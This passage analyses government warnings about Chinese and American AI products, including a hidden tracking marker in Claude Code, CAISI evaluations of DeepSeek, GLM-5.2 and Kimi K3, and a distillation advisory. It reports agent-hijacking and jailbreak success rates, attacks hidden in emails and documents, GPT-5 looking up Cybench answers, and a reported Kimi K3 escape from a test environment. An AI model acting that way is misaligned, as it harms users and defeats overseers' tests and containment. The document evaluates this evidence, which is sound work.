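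According to Chow, Anthropic responded to the Chinese alert by saying that users in China were never supposed to have the tool. This is correct, as Anthropic blocks users in China, who reach the tool through VPNs and resellers. It is also a partly reasonable defense, because people who break a supplier's terms can't expect the supplier to help them hide it. But it doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. The checking code was in every customer's copy, wherever they lived. Many online services keep their fraud detection secret, but they usually run it on their own servers, while this code ran on the customer's computer.

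Alibaba reacted before the Chinese government did. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) reported that an internal notice on 2 July put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software and banned employees from using it at work from 10 July. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) placed the ban at the end of several weeks of conflict, after Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its models.

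Alibaba had commercial reasons for the ban, since it makes a competing tool called Qoder. It also had an unusually direct reason to worry, because one of its internet addresses was on the hidden list. Other Chinese companies had similar reasons to worry. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Ant were getting around Anthropic's restrictions through cloud services, subsidiaries in Singapore and VPNs, according to The Decoder. A tool that reports such arrangements is a problem for a company that relies on them, even if they break the supplier's rules.

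In the same month, analysts expected Chinese programmers to switch to domestic tools such as Qoder, ByteDance's Trae and Tencent's CodeBuddy, according to Stan's *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (2026). MLex's *China cybersecurity unit warns against Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) connected the alert to Beijing's wider efforts to tighten control over strategic AI technologies. Chen Yixin's September warning about leaks through foreign AI products applies to Claude Code whether or not the tool contains a hidden marker.

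### The four checks

*Can outsiders test the claim?* Nobody could test the regulator's charge against the H20, because it described no mechanism. In the invented example from the discussion of warnings as political acts, a vague warning from a rival raises a listener's belief in a hidden channel from 10% to about 14%. The regulator then published no proof for more than a year. Suppose it had a 40% chance of publishing proof in that time if the chip had a backdoor, and a 1% chance of publishing something convincing but wrong if it didn't. Its silence then multiplies the odds by 0.60 / 0.99, or about 0.61, and the listener's belief falls to about 9%, close to where it started.

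Anyone with an old copy of Claude Code could test the alert's claim, and several people had already done so. Even when a warning can be tested, the fault may be an accident, but Anthropic's confirmation ruled that out. The alert still told well-informed readers very little that was new. *Claude Code's Future in China?*, from the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that the story was already dominating the country's tech media. The alert, the Alibaba notice and the Reddit post all concern the same code, so they are not three separate findings.

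A warning is more likely to be sincere if the government issuing it has something to lose. When China discouraged purchases of the H20, its AI companies gave up computing power that domestic chips struggled to replace, which is some evidence of sincerity. However, the companies bore most of the loss, and a government that wanted to build up its own chipmakers might have accepted it without believing in a backdoor. Officials gave up almost nothing by issuing the Claude Code alert, since Anthropic didn't sell the tool in China.

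*Does the speaker apply the same standard at home?* The regulator announced no similar inquiry into Huawei's Ascend chips. It could argue that Washington can't give Huawei orders, but that wouldn't justify exempting Chinese software that sends out data without telling the user. In July 2025 a developer reported that ByteDance's Trae kept sending usage data after the user turned reporting off. Chinese officials could examine Trae and Qoder as Schmalbach examined Claude Code, by comparing one version with the next, and publish the results.

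American legislators have a similar problem with chips. Many of them would treat a tracking device in imported Chinese equipment as proof of hostile intent, yet the Chip Security Act would require one in American exports. The Act's supporters can reply that this requirement would be public, which is a real difference, but a Chinese customer would still be buying a chip that someone else can track.

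*Would the speaker drop the warning in a deal?* Washington dropped its objection to the H20 while negotiating over magnets, and then took a share of the revenue. Beijing's conduct is less clear. If it approved some purchases of the H200, that is hard to reconcile with a serious fear of backdoors, because the H200 and the H20 belong to the same generation and a backdoor in one would probably be in the other. Nvidia may have satisfied the regulator in private, but if so, Chinese owners of the H20 deserved to know.

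The vulnerability database, by contrast, accepted an upgrade to a clean version of Claude Code, so Anthropic could resolve the warning by fixing the fault. An agency that only wanted to move programmers to Chinese tools would have had no reason to recommend a newer version of the American one. Alibaba's ban made no exception for clean versions, even though Anthropic had released one without the marker before the ban took effect.

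## Do tests of Chinese AI models show what officials say?

Programmers could check China's alert about Claude Code by reading the program. An AI model consists of billions of numbers and can't be checked that way, so testers have to give it tasks and measure how it responds. The US government has published several such tests of Chinese models, and American legislators cite them as evidence.

The first evaluation appeared on 30 September 2025. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

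### The 2025 results

To measure agent hijacking, CAISI ran the models as agents in a simulated environment and gave them malicious instructions meant to derail the user's task. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over login details.

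A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%, so the rates behind it matter. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts, and the leading American model wrote them in none.

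CAISI tested jailbreaking by sending overtly malicious requests with a common technique for getting past a model's refusals. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, writes in Just Security that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds.

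CAISI also asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and counted the answers that repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models gave four times as many such answers as the American ones, but the rates were fairly low and the gap depended on the language. In English, DeepSeek's rate was about twice as high, according to Ticong's figures.

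| Behaviour | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tries to send out login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Hijacked agent writes phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) |
| Model answers malicious requests when jailbroken | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Model repeats misleading party claims in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Model repeats misleading party claims in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

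A jailbroken model helps its user harm others, and anyone who holds the weights can get the same help by retraining the model. A hijacked agent harms its user, so a company choosing a model should probably care most about the hijacking results.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 37% chance of working and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.63⁵, or 90%. At 4% per attempt, the attacker needs about 57 attempts to reach 90%. The American models are much safer against someone who sends a few emails, but not against someone who sends thousands. In a public contest that CAISI helped analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 hijacking attempts on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

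The DeepSeek models also scored lower on tests of ability. On the 40 Cybench hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 scored 40%. CAISI read transcripts of Cybench runs and found that GPT-5 had looked up the answer online three times, while DeepSeek's R1 models never had. If each lookup had earned GPT-5 credit for an exercise it would otherwise have failed, the three would account for about 8 of the 34 points between GPT-5 and V3.1.

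### From DeepSeek to "foreign AI"

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, drew a much wider conclusion in the same announcement. He said that "American AI dominates", and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI tested models from only one foreign company, and none from France, Canada or South Korea, so its results can't support claims about foreign AI in general. Lutnick also treated weak performance and danger to users as the same finding. A model that solves fewer hacking exercises is less useful to both security teams and criminals. Only the hijacking, jailbreaking and narrative results concern danger to users.

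Others went less far beyond the evidence. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes the view that the evaluation confirmed that “PRC [Chinese] models are easier to subvert”. This was a reasonable guess from three models by one developer, but the later tests only partly support it.

### The critics' objections

The American developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation a "political hit piece" and objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft. He is right, but CAISI didn't claim to have found any. Its findings are about how the models behave and how easily attackers can misuse them.

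Hartford invites readers to run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines and watch the network, where they will see no data leave. That test works for a model that only answers questions. But if an agent has access to the user's email, an attacker who hijacks it can make it send data to them, and that attacker may have no connection with DeepSeek or Beijing. The hijacking result therefore shows a risk that Hartford's test doesn't cover, but it isn't evidence of Chinese spying.

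He also accuses the testers of confusing DeepSeek's own service with the model that anyone can download, a mistake critics also found in OpenAI's filing. But Ticong reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally, so its results do apply to the downloaded model, and the slanted answers must have come from training. Hartford's objection is stronger when applied to officials who cite these results as evidence about where users' data goes.

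He is partly mistaken that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, because the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. Ticong puts the American models' compliance rate under jailbreaks at between 5% and 12%. If that test included gpt-oss, a developer can train a model to refuse such requests and still publish its weights.

Hartford is right that Llama, from the American company Meta, and Mistral, from France, were missing, and including them would have changed the comparison. *Breaking the Code* (2025) tested whether AI coding agents would write malicious programs on request. Attacks using only a written prompt succeeded more than 70% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and two Llama models, compared with 19% against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 10% against its o1. By this measure, R1 resembled American and French open-weight models, which suggests that resistance depends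 on how much work a developer puts into it.

A related objection is that testers compare Chinese model weights without added filters to American services that have them. GPT-5 and Opus 4 have no public weights, so customers reach them through servers where the provider can add filters. In the appendix to a later report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI explained that it left the American companies' filters on for the safety and security tests and added none to the Chinese models. This matches what a customer would get from each, unless the customer adds a filter to the downloaded model, as Hartford recommends. But it is a poor way to compare how well the developers trained the models themselves.

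For the tests of ability, CAISI turned those filters off in the American models so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. Each choice suits what the test measures. But a reader who combines the two sets of results will picture an American model with both the full ability and the full protection, which the public can't buy.

Hartford also objects to private benchmarks, because outsiders can't repeat the tests. CAISI has a reason to keep some private, since a developer can train a model on public questions and inflate its score. A trusted foreign laboratory could repeat the private tests without publishing them.

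His last objection is that CAISI looked for Chinese bias but not American bias. This is true, and it is a serious gap in an evaluation that officials used to rank models by country.

### What other testers found

Independent tests mostly support CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's early models had weak safeguards. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) describes the Cisco test of DeepSeek that OpenAI cited to the White House. This agreement weakens Wang Lihong's charge that unnamed countries fabricated test reports, if the charge referred to the American jailbreaking results.

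DeepSeek's later models vary a great deal in how often they give harmful answers. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested models first with plain requests and then with jailbreaks. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time without jailbreaks and 9.6% of the time with them. For its variant V3.2-Speciale, the rates were 12% and 45%. Anthropic's Claude models almost never gave harmful answers. A warning about "DeepSeek" as a whole would overstate the risk of V3.2 or understate that of V3.2-Speciale.

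Chinese researchers have also worked on the fault. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says resists jailbreaks better and blocks nearly all common threats. That supports both sides a little, because Huawei thought the fault was worth fixing and apparently could fix it by training.

The evidence on political slant is harder to interpret. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) tested five leading Chinese chatbots on false narratives that Beijing promotes and found that they failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. This is far above CAISI's 5% to 12%, partly because NewsGuard asked only about those narratives. NewsGuard also counted the statement that Taiwan is part of China as false, so some of the failures are disputes over Taiwan's status, on which Chinese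 chatbots predictably follow Beijing.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots using more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The chatbots gave almost the same refusals and official lines to questions in English, French and Japanese as to questions in Mandarin. CAISI, however, found large differences between languages in the models it ran itself. One possible reason is that a company can put the same filter on its chatbot in every language, while what a model learns varies with the language of its training text.

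The slant in the weights seems hard to remove. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to get rid of the official messaging. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, found bias, particularly in R1, in answers about culture and lifestyle as well as politics.

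American models show Chinese state influence too. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English, and had the answers rated on how favourable they were to Chinese leaders and institutions. If language made no difference, the Chinese answer would be more favourable about 50% of the time. It was more favourable 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. *Model Audit* reports the same pattern in all nine commercial models it covers, including newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

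The likely cause is that Chinese-language training text contains a lot of state media. The researchers retrained a model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text and asked it whether China is an autocracy. The original model had answered yes, but the retrained one described China as a democracy. This can happen to an American company's model without any order from Beijing. However, the test compares each model only with itself, so a Claude model could be more favorable to Chinese leaders in Chinese than in English and still be more critical of them than DeepSeek is in either language.

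Remler reports that when the American security company CrowdStrike put topics that Beijing considers sensitive into its prompts, DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities. A normal rate of 20%, for example, would rise to as much as 30%. This doesn't show that anyone planned the effect, since training a model to avoid certain subjects could have side effects on its other work.

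### How the later assessments changed

By July 2026, CAISI had published assessments of four more Chinese models. These cover less of what officials warn about and are written more like laboratory reports.

| Model | Published | Hijacking and safeguards | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Both | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Neither | Yes |
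| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Neither | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Both | No |
| Kimi K3 (with Britain) | July 2026 | Safeguards against cyberattacks only | No |

CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 93% on one mathematics test, compared with 92% for GPT-5. It agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the DeepSeek report. Remler writes that CAISI has found this alignment “deepening with every new Chinese model” in Mandarin, English and other languages. Kimi K2 Thinking is a counterexample, because it was less slanted in English than DeepSeek's R1-0528 and no more slanted in Chinese.

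CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method from school testing that estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a lead that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

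CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is better because it chose its benchmarks in advance and two of them were not public. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had announced that an American model was 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best. It would have had little reason to publish this reversal if it existed only to promote American products.

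The GLM-5.2 assessment has the most detail on safety. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, released the model in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. CAISI gave it a simulated workspace and hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The second test matters more, because a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. CAISI had seen this with an American model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the old attacks, but attacks CAISI designed for that version succeeded far more often.

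GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component, without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

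So the claim that Chinese models are easy to hijack fits DeepSeek's 2025 models much better than GLM-5.2. Remler wrote after this assessment that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a sensible testing standard. The biology and attack-building results support that view, but the hijacking result suggests that a Chinese developer could meet such a standard.

Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI for the next assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. The testers asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers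 noted that the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

The two bodies described what Kimi K3 could do, compared it with other models and listed the limits of the test. Neither called the model dangerous to rely on, and no minister commented in the announcement. A network manager in Britain or Brazil could use the findings whatever they thought of American policy.

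UK AISI's own study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 matched an American model released four months before it. It conflicts with Lutnick's description of DeepSeek as "trailing far behind", though he said that when the gap was wider.

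In August, Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen the model's controls. Two weeks is short, and users can remove the controls after the release, but Z.ai was making a safety claim against its own product.

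### What CAISI kept to itself

The 2025 report might have come out much sooner if department leaders had not held back the early results for R1, as Remler says they did. That is one insider's account, but it is consistent with the dates, since CAISI published nothing on R1 until the end of September. If officials thought the model was dangerous, many people downloaded it in the meantime without a warning. Officials also missed a chance to influence buyers, so the delay fits indecision better than a campaign against DeepSeek.

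Members of both parties later complained that CAISI was publishing too little. On 26 June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about press reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He noted that an executive order of 2 June had set up a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, saying that its reports helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

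CAISI published its GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments the following month, so either the reports overstated the order or the White House relented. Neither assessment covered political slant. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, raised this in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, pointing out that the president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also noted that one CAISI director had lasted four days in April and the next had resigned in July after three months.

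Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future models for propaganda. He also cited a report that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. That behaviour is closer to misalignment than most of what officials complain about in Chinese AI, but he didn't compare it with how American models behave in similar tests.

CAISI has not published political-slant scores for the newer models, and it is unclear why. The models may have done better, since an administration eager to criticise Chinese AI would have had a reason to publish bad scores. It is equally possible that CAISI stopped running the test or that somebody stopped the release. Classified tests create a similar difficulty, because officials can cite results that outsiders cannot check.

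### The distillation advisory

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made a different kind of claim, about how Chinese models were trained. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had sent millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and trained their own models on the answers. The agencies accepted that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a legitimate technique. They objected to the scale, the breach of the American companies' terms of use, and the aim of copying abilities that those companies restrict. They described the practice as the core of the six companies' strategy.

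The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, which is a weaker charge than saying the government ordered it. American officials knew about many things American technology companies did that the officials had not ordered.

Some of the advisory concerns security. Copying could give a rival state's companies software engineering skills that are useful for cyberattacks, and the agencies told American companies how to detect copying and share intelligence about it. But much of the advisory describes commercial harm. The agencies listed nine kinds of skill for DeepSeek, most of them things like legal work, answering questions and creative writing, and none specifically military. They also complained that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the copied data. The omission matters to investors and competitors, but it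 doesn't make the model more dangerous to use.

The House chairmen linked copying to safety by arguing to Anysphere that copies keep the abilities of the original models and lose the safeguards. The agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suspected Z.ai's GLM-5.2 of being a copy of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. If GLM-5.2 is a copy, it fits the chairmen's argument poorly, because it had better defences against hijacking than other Chinese models, though it still helped to build attacks.

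The agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the copied answers would be worth less. Customers wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing. Remler's main argument against using Chinese models online was that customers can't tell whether the maker has altered the answers. The advisory, which came a few months after Anthropic admitted to the hidden marker in Claude Code, gives foreign customers of American models the same reason to worry.

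### Dates that don't fit

The agencies stated that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating both R1 and V3, so a fair check of the claim has to include the later versions.

| DeepSeek model | Release | After GPT-5? | After Claude Sonnet 4.5? |
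|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | No | No |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | No | No |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | No | No |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | By two weeks | No |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | Yes | Same day |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Yes | Yes |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot have been sources for the original V3 or for any version of R1 in the table. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only models on the list that had clearly come out before R1. Claude 3.7 and the Gemini 2.5 previews could have contributed to R1-0528. DeepSeek could have used both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2, but only if "V3" means the whole family and the period runs to the end of 2025. A reader could stretch "mid-2025" to August, when GPT-5 came out, but not to late September, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

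The agencies most likely combined several episodes and gave them the dates of the earlier ones. DeepSeek might instead have had access to unreleased models, but the agencies don't allege that. Their central claim doesn't depend on that paragraph, and Anthropic had made similar accusations against several Chinese companies based on its own records. Still, requests to a model leave dated logs, so a mistake like this suggests that the agencies were summarising other people's summaries, and it should make readers more cautious about the details they can't check.

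The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot did not need to bypass any restriction to use it. Including it makes the campaign look slightly larger without adding evidence of wrongdoing.

### The Chinese reply

China's commerce ministry had already used timing to argue against charges of copying. That argument is weak for models that came out months after the American ones, but it is conclusive for R1 and GPT-5, because R1 came out first.

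In a passage reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general text.

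This is plausible, since the web contains a lot of chatbot text, and it could explain why V3 sometimes resembles an OpenAI model. But the denial about web pages covers only the base model, so it doesn't address the main accusation. Developers usually distil at a later stage, when they train the base model on examples of good answers and reasoning, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek wanted data for that stage.

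Both sides could settle more of this dispute by publishing evidence. DeepSeek could publish the sources of the examples it trained on after pre-training, at least for R1, which is now an old model. The American agencies could publish the number of requests per month to each copied model without revealing how they traced the requests. If those counts showed that requests to GPT-5 began in August 2025 and rose before DeepSeek released V3.2, they would correct the agencies' dates and strengthen their case.

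## Do the warnings move buyers and opinion?

Buyers can ignore even a well-supported warning. After the 2012 warning about Huawei, American phone companies, most of them small and rural, kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. They had much less choice from November 2019, when the Federal Communications Commission barred them from spending federal subsidies on it.

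A fall in sales after such a rule is poor evidence that the warning persuaded anyone, because a ban stops people from choosing the product and a supply cut removes the product or the parts needed to make it. Governments often use warnings, bans and supply cuts within a few months of one another, so the useful comparisons are with places or products where only one of them applied.

### Huawei's sales by region

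Huawei's annual reports allow a rough comparison. They don't give network sales by region, so the regional columns below include phones and everything else Huawei sells. The last column covers only worldwide sales to phone companies. All figures are in billions of yuan, as Huawei first published them.

| Year | China | Europe, Middle East and Africa | Asia Pacific | Americas | Sales to phone companies |
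|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 507 | 206 | 71 | 52 | 297 |
| 2020 | 585 | 181 | 64 | 40 | 303 |
| 2021 | 413 | 131 | 54 | 29 | 281 |
| 2022 | 404 | 149 | 48 | 32 | 284 |
| 2024 | 615 | 148 | 43 | 36 | Not given separately |

American officials pressed their allies hardest over Huawei in 2019 and early 2020. Huawei's sales to phone companies grew by 3.8% in 2019 and hardly changed in 2020. In 2021, after the American chip rule of May 2020 had cut Huawei off from components, its total sales fell by 27% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and by 29% in China, where officials weren't warning anyone against the company. Because the fall was just as steep in China, foreign warnings can't explain it. Most of the loss was in phones, partly because Huawei had sold its Honor brand under pressure from the sanctions, while sales to phone companies fell by only 7%.

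The warnings may explain some of the gap that opened a year earlier, when Huawei's sales rose by 15% in China and fell by 12% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. But American sanctions had also kept Google's apps off Huawei's new phones since May 2019. That hurt the phones abroad but not in China, where Google's apps were already unavailable.

Germany is a clearer test of whether warnings alone move network operators, because its operators had heard the same warnings as British ones but their government had not yet made them change supplier. Strand Consult, a Danish telecoms consultancy, estimated in 2022 that Chinese suppliers provided 59% of Germany's 5G radio equipment, compared with 57% of its 4G equipment. Norway is a counterexample, since no operator there chose Huawei even though the rules did not exclude it.

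The American campaign against Kaspersky before 2024 may be the closest case to a warning without a ban. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove the company's software, but other Americans could still buy it. Kaspersky reported that its North American sales fell by 8% in 2017 and by about a quarter in 2018, while its worldwide sales grew in both years. The effect of the warnings can't be fully separated from reduced availability, because Best Buy stopped selling the software. Antivirus software is also unusually easy to replace, and its buyers already worry about security.

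### Nvidia's sales in China

On 31 July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor. Nvidia's reported sales to China, including Hong Kong, fell sharply over the next six months. The company counts sales by where the direct customer has its headquarters.

| Six months ending | Sales to Chinese customers | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $13.6 billion | Washington blocked the H20 chip from April |
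| January 2026 | $6.0 billion | Beijing told firms not to buy certain Nvidia chips |
| July 2026 | $12.4 billion | Washington licensed the H200 and Beijing limited imports |

The first and last figures come from Nvidia's report for the quarter to July (Nvidia, 2026). The middle figure is the full-year total of $19.7 billion, from the *Segment Information* note to Nvidia's annual accounts, minus the first figure. That total was 21% lower than the previous year's.

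Nvidia's sales in China had begun to fall before Beijing summoned the company over an alleged backdoor in its chips. Fortune (2025) reported that sales billed to China had dropped to $2.8 billion in a quarter, from $3.7 billion a year earlier. That quarter ended on 27 July 2025, four days before the summons, so the allegation did not cause the drop. The American licence requirement is a much more likely cause.

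Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip give a clearer picture of what happened after the warning. In August 2025 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said the company could sell as much as $5 billion of H20 chips in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased. It sold about $50 million, or 1% of that sum, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. Kress called the sales "insignificant", according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. The gap of nearly $5 billion is an upper limit on what Beijing's intervention cost Nvidia that quarter. It can't be attributed to the warning alone, because the authorities had also advised firms against the chip and the American government had only just agreed to license it.

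In the quarter to July 2026, Chinese customers bought $7.9 billion of Nvidia products, about twice as much as a year earlier. Very little of this was the H200, the chip Washington had licensed. Shipments of that generation to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Nvidia classifies sales by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, and cautions that the end customer and the place of delivery may be elsewhere. A Chinese server maker that sells machines in Europe counts as a Chinese customer, and so might a Chinese company that equips a data centre in Malaysia. The total therefore can't show how many Chinese users still trust the chips, but it gives no sign that Chinese customers were abandoning Nvidia in large numbers.

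Nvidia's H200 sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and then the company stopped shipping the chip without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Import restrictions seem a more likely explanation for the halt than a loss of trust among buyers. Companies that believed an American official could switch off the H200 would probably not have wanted 10,000 of them, unless they were so short of computing power that they accepted the risk. Nvidia wrote in its July accounts that demand for the H200 had "diminished", and it took a $0.4 billion charge for unsold stock, but demand tends to fall when the government has to approve each import.

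Stan reported that analysts expected a move to Chinese tools, but this is hard to confirm because nobody has published figures for Claude Code's use in China before and after the July 2026 alert. Even good figures wouldn't isolate the alert's effect, because Anthropic already barred users in China and Alibaba's staff ban came before the alert.

### Chinese models since 2025

Governments that restricted DeepSeek did so mostly on their own machines.

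| Place | Date | Restriction on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | Privacy regulator orders it to stop processing Italians' data |
| Taiwan | January 2025 | Barred from government agencies |
| Texas | January 2025 | Barred from state government devices |
| Australia | February 2025 | Barred from federal government systems and devices |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Several ministries block it; the app leaves app stores until late April |
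| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Barred from public administration |

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to CAISI. This doesn't necessarily mean that the bans and warnings failed, because most of the bans concerned DeepSeek's app, which could have lost users while the downloadable models gained them.

Growth alone also can't show that a warning had no effect. Suppose downloads of a model that officials warned about rise from 100,000 to 1.1 million, while downloads of a similar model without a warning rise from 100,000 to 1.5 million. The first model's downloads have grown elevenfold but are still 27% lower than if they had kept pace with the second's. In early 2025 there was no similar model to compare DeepSeek with, and the official warnings were part of the publicity that made it famous.

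More recent figures show Chinese models spreading well beyond DeepSeek. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. The House committees' November 2026 report puts their share at 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The two counts may not cover the same models, so the rise could be smaller than it looks.

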